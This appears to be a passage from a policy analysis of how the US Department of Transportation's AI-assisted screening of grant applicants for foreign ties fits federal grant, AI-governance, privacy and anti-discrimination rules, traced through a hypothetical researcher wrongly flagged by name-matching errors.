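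DOT must also assess risk before it makes a grant, under section 200.206 of Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Federal agency review of risk posed by applicants* (eCFR, 2024). An agency must check databases on applicants' eligibility and financial integrity. For larger grants, it must also read non-public records in SAM about the applicant and certain related organizations, such as its owner.

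The agency must then do a broader risk assessment. It should consider the applicant's financial stability, management systems, past performance, audit findings, and ability to meet legal requirements. Foreign ties are not on this list, but agencies may consider other risks, and the legal requirements could include research security rules. For example, a university cannot meet the CHIPS Act's requirements if its lead scientist is in a malign foreign talent recruitment program.

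Another part of the rule, which requires an agency to describe its risk criteria in its funding announcement, is more useful to Zhang. In the risk review section of its notice for the university centers, DOT described only a check of two databases on past performance. If DOT rejected an application because of a foreign tie found elsewhere, the university could object that DOT had never announced that criterion.

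DOT could reply that applicants had promised to comply with all federal laws and policies, including those on research security. The university seems to have the better argument, because applicants can't learn from a general promise to obey the law that DOT will search for their foreign ties, or how it will grade them. But the university can make this argument only if it knows why DOT rejected its application.

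The rule covers grants, so it does not apply to DOT's small-business awards, which are contracts. It may also change. The Office of Management and Budget's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), a proposal published in May, would rewrite the government-wide grant rules to increase oversight, and DOT is one of the agencies involved. A stopgap funding law signed on September 2 bars the budget office from finishing the rewrite until after December 11, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

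### The White House rules on high-impact AI

Section 200.206 does not mention AI. The main safeguards for federal AI come from M-25-21, a White House budget office memo issued on April 3, 2025. Under the memo, AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. The effect must be on rights or safety, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

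The legal alert *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* lists seven practices that agencies must follow for high-impact AI. The right-hand column below gives examples of how DOT could apply them to grant screening. DOT is not known to have taken these steps.

| Required practice | What it could mean for grant screening |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Run the tool on past applicants whose ties are known, and count its wrong flags |
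| Impact assessment | Record the tool's purpose, its expected benefit and whom its errors would harm |
| Ongoing monitoring | Track how many flags turn out to be wrong |
| Staff training | Teach analysts how software confuses people with similar names |
| Human oversight and accountability | Give a named official the time and authority to overrule a flag |
| Remedies or appeals | Let a flagged applicant contest the result |
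| Consultation and feedback | Ask universities and researchers about problems with the screening |

Agencies had 365 days to document these practices, so the deadline was April 3, 2026, six months before Graham's article. If DOT's screening was high-impact and already in use by that date, the department should have had the documentation ready.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices, but the agency must publish the waiver and report it to the White House budget office. Outsiders could therefore learn more about the tool from any waiver for grant screening.

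An agency can also conclude that its AI is not high-impact, even for a use that the memorandum presumes is high-impact. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the government's personnel office, explains how to rebut that presumption. The agency must notify its chief AI officer in writing that the use does not fit the definition, for example because the output is not a principal basis for the decision.

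### Does DOT's screening qualify?

Whether the software's output is a principal basis for a refusal depends on what happens between the flag and the refusal. If the software removed high-risk applicants from the competition before anyone read their files, its output would clearly be a principal basis for rejecting them. If it only found web pages and papers, and an analyst then verified each tie and asked the applicant about it, the refusal would rest on the analyst's findings. It is not established where DOT's practice falls between these extremes.

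The best argument that the screening is not high-impact is that a flag only prompts a closer look. DOT could also argue that the definition does not cover competitive research grants. The department's own version refers to access to "critical government resources or services" and to "education, housing, insurance, credit, employment, and other programs". Most of these are things people need to live and work, whereas a university that loses one grant can apply for others.

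On the other hand, the definition requires only *a* principal basis, so a flag could qualify even if the analyst had other reasons too. It also covers effects on an "entity", which includes the university that formally applies. Losing a center worth several million dollars is a material effect, and "other programs" could easily include a grant program. Searching a person's career for foreign ties affects privacy whether or not the person wins the grant.

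Even with human review, a decision can rest entirely on the software's output. Zhang's analyst had the authority to reject the flag but adopted the software's mistaken profile without checking it.

DOT could use its own records to test whether analysts review flags independently. If real ties are rare, most flags are likely to be false positives, so independent reviewers should reject many of them. If analysts accept nearly all flags, either the tool is extraordinarily accurate or they are relying on it too much.

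Treating the screening as high-impact is safer until DOT has such figures. A careful agency would want to follow most of the required practices anyway, and the appeal is the easiest way to catch a mistake like Zhang's. The main drawback is delay, which should be manageable with so few applicants.

### What DOT's own rules add

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) sets out who decides whether a use of AI is high-impact. The DOT office that wants to use the AI first assesses the use and records its assessment in an internal database. The department's chief data and AI officer reviews the assessment and, if the use might be high-impact, consults a committee of experts in safety, security, privacy and civil rights. The officer then makes the final decision.

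A DOT office that disagrees with a high-impact label can appeal to a board chaired by the Deputy Secretary. The plan describes no such appeal for applicants, so a flagged researcher might have no way to argue that the screening should have been labeled high-impact.

Before using high-impact AI, the office must get approval for an impact assessment and a plan for managing the risks. It must also maintain a process that does not depend on AI, so that work can continue if the department suspends the system. For grant screening, that could mean keeping enough trained analysts to check applicants by hand.

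Under the plan, the expert committee reviews and approves the operational deployment of all AI uses, so DOT's screening should have gone through the committee even if nobody considered it high-impact. But much of the plan describes intentions, and DOT promised to carry it out only "commensurate with available resources".

A newer AI policy from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) has a header dated August 26, 2026, but gives its effective date as "July XX, 2026". It requires a qualified employee to review and validate AI results used for "a final DOT action document". This requirement would help Zhang if DOT counts a security assessment or a rejection as such a document, but the policy does not define the term.

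The policy is stricter about DOT's own personnel matters, where the department's lawyers must ensure that nobody treats AI outputs as "independent factual findings or credibility determinations". Zhang needs the same protection, but the policy has no equivalent for grant applicants.

DOT offices can ask for a waiver from the policy for "a compelling business reason". That standard sounds easier to meet than the compliance plan's test for waiving the high-impact safeguards, which is that following them would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The looser test presumably does not replace the stricter one, because the White House memorandum still applies.

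DOT offices also have up to six months to list AI they were using before the policy took effect. That period runs into early 2027, so the department's central list may still be incomplete.

The record-keeping rule could matter most to Zhang. DOT automatically destroys the prompts and outputs of generative AI after seven days. In the 2026 competition for university centers, applications were due on February 20 and DOT planned to make awards on May 1. If a language model had written a mistaken summary of Zhang's career on March 2, DOT would have deleted it by about March 9, more than seven weeks before the awards.

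Staff must move any official record into a proper filing system before then. A summary that influenced a refusal ought to count as a record, because DOT classifies records by the business function they serve, whether or not AI produced them. But someone has to recognize it as one and save it within a week. If nobody does, Zhang may be unable to find out what the software got wrong.

### Race, ethnicity and national origin

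The CHIPS and Science Act, which probably applies to DOT, bars agencies from targeting people by race, ethnicity or national origin when they carry out its research security rules. Looking for ties to China does not in itself break this rule, because the same search would apply to an American-born scientist with a contract in Wuhan, such as Charles Lieber, the Harvard chemist convicted in 2021.

Raising Zhang's risk grade because of a Chinese surname or birthplace would be a clear violation. The harder case is a tool that ignores ethnicity but wrongly merges the records of people with common Chinese names more often than those of other people. DOT could argue that this is an error and not targeting. That defense would be less convincing if the department knew about the pattern and kept using the tool without correcting it.

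Zhang would find it very hard to prove either kind of violation. One applicant's file can show that the software made a mistake, but showing that it makes the same mistake more often about people of one ethnicity takes data on many applicants. GAO found that only one of the five largest research funders had the demographic data to check.

Without asking anyone's race, DOT could check whether analysts reject flags more often for people with very common names than for everyone else. It could also run the same file under two names to see whether the name alone changes the risk grade. That test would not catch records matched to the wrong person, because someone has already matched the records in the file to the right one.

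DOT's policy requires the department's senior privacy official to identify risks to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, direct efforts to reduce them, and consult DOT's civil rights office.

### Can Zhang see the file?

The Privacy Act of 1974 covers any "system of records", meaning a group of records from which an agency retrieves information about people by name or another personal identifier. The agency must publish a notice that describes the system, its purposes, and how people can see their records and contest inaccurate ones. If DOT keeps screening results that staff look up by researchers' names, it probably needs such a notice.

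It is unclear which notice covers screened grant applicants. DOT's notice on personnel security records, published in the Federal Register as *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2024), comes close. These records include investigation reports and details of foreign travel and contacts, and they can cover members of the public. But DOT keeps them to check whether people are suitable for DOT jobs and eligible for security clearances. Grants appear only in the notice's list of reasons for sharing records with other agencies, so it is a poor fit for a program that screens professors applying for research money.

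DOT may have another notice that covers the screening. It could also argue that the act does not require one if staff retrieve the files by proposal number or university and never by a person's name. That argument would be hard to maintain because the software is designed to look up individual people.

If the personnel security notice applied, Zhang could write to DOT's Office of Security to ask whether it held a file. The request would need to describe the records and include a signature, either notarized or made under penalty of perjury. Zhang could then contest anything inaccurate, such as the job at the military university.

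The act gives these rights only to US citizens and lawful permanent residents, so neither a university nor a researcher on a work visa could rely on it. DOT may also refuse access to material compiled solely to decide whether someone is suitable for a federal job or eligible to see classified information. The notice does not list grant decisions among these exceptions, and that omission would help Zhang.

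The same notice allows DOT to give records from the system to another agency that requests them for a grant decision, and to refer signs of a possible legal violation to investigators. If DOT stored Zhang's profile in that system, the false match could affect Zhang's application to a different agency years later.

### What Zhang and the university can do

The simplest remedy is to let a flagged applicant explain before the decision. NSPM-33, the 2021 disclosure memorandum, already calls for agencies to let people correct their mistakes, and DOT reserved the right to ask applicants to its university centers for more information. One email could resolve Zhang's case, because Zhang could easily document both of the software's errors.

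But DOT does not clearly promise to send that email. In its notice for the centers, it promised to notify applicants it rejected in an initial check as incomplete, non-responsive or ineligible, but made no similar promise to those who fail the later risk review. If the screening is high-impact, the White House memorandum requires a remedy or appeal, which would be of little use unless DOT told applicants it had flagged them.

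Section 200.206 also allows mitigation. OpenGrants' *Pre-Award Risk Assessment*, a guide for applicants, says that a bad assessment usually leads to conditions rather than rejection, and that the agency must remove the conditions once the recipient has met them.

Mitigation works well for a researcher who has a real foreign post and is willing to give it up. It does little for Zhang, because the post linked to Zhang belongs to someone else and Zhang cannot resign from it. People whom software has wrongly flagged need the agency to correct its record, and an offer of mitigation may even suggest that the record is right.

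The university's interests may also differ from Zhang's. The university is the applicant and wants the money, so if DOT raised a concern informally, the university might find it quicker to replace Zhang on the application than to argue. Zhang would then have lost the work without any finding of wrongdoing, and DOT would not have to explain a refusal.

Once the competition ends, applicants to the university centers can ask for copies of the materials DOT used to evaluate their applications. DOT offers these partly as feedback for future applications, and requesting them at that stage would not win back the grant. The notice gives this right to applicants, so the university would have to make the request and decide whether to share the results with Zhang.

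It is unclear whether the materials would include security findings. DOT uses the word "evaluate" mainly for the expert panels that judge merit, and describes the risk review under a separate heading. On that reading, Zhang's university would get the panel's comments and nothing about the flag. But the notice covers both reviews in its section on how DOT reviews applications, and a finding that led DOT to reject a proposal was surely part of how it evaluated that proposal. The university should ask for the security findings explicitly and make DOT give a reason if it withholds them.

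Zhang could also file a freedom of information request, which is open to noncitizens. Agencies can withhold some material, but Defense News used such a request to obtain a redacted version of the Pentagon watchdog's classified report on academic research.

Losing one grant is much less serious than debarment, which excludes a person or organization from federal awards across the government. Agencies record exclusions in SAM and must check for them under guidelines in the eCFR. A screening flag does not put Zhang on that list. However, a debarred researcher knows about the exclusion and can contest it, while a researcher with a secret flag may keep losing grants without knowing why.

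### How much DOT should reveal

The government has some good reasons for secrecy. An applicant who knew exactly which databases DOT searched could remove a job from a web page or list it under a different spelling. Some evidence may come from intelligence agencies or confidential informants, and disclosing it could expose them. C4ISRNET reported that the Pentagon normally keeps its threat assessment criteria secret.

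Withholding the evidence from applicants makes the screening less accurate as well as less fair, because mistakes are harder to catch. Zhang could notice in seconds that the papers belong to someone else, while an analyst who does not know Zhang might need hours or might never suspect a problem.

Full secrecy would also fit badly with existing rules. Agencies must announce their risk criteria for grants, and DOT's AI policy calls for "the most transparency practicable, as permitted by law". DOT already publishes a fairly detailed list of what it examines in small firms, which suggests it could do the same for universities without making the review useless.

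A reasonable compromise would be to publish the kinds of ties and records that DOT considers but keep the exact searches and weights secret. DOT could also tell a flagged applicant which tie it thinks it has found and ask for an explanation before deciding. This would alert a dishonest applicant that DOT had found the tie, which is a real drawback if the evidence came from an informant, but a small one if it came from a university's public web page.
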